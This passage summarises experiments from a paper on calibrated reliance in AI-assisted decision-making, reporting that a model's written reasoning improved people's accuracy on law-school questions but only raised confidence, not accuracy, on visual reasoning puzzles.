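Written reasons can help in the same way if readers can check them. In a further experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 people answered ten law-school admission questions with help from a model that was right on six. People who saw the model's written reasoning were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answer and 47.0 per cent for those who saw its probability for each option. The group that saw the reasoning accepted more of the model's right answers (89.2 per cent against 62.5 with the answer alone) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5 per cent against 27.5). Each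 group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large.

The same paper found no such benefit in its experiment with visual reasoning puzzles. After people had seen the model's answer, adding an explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but did not improve their accuracy. A verbal account of a visual pattern may be harder to check than an argument about a law-school question, which contains all the premises the reader needs. In both experiments, the explanations were about the answer, not the model's uncertainty.
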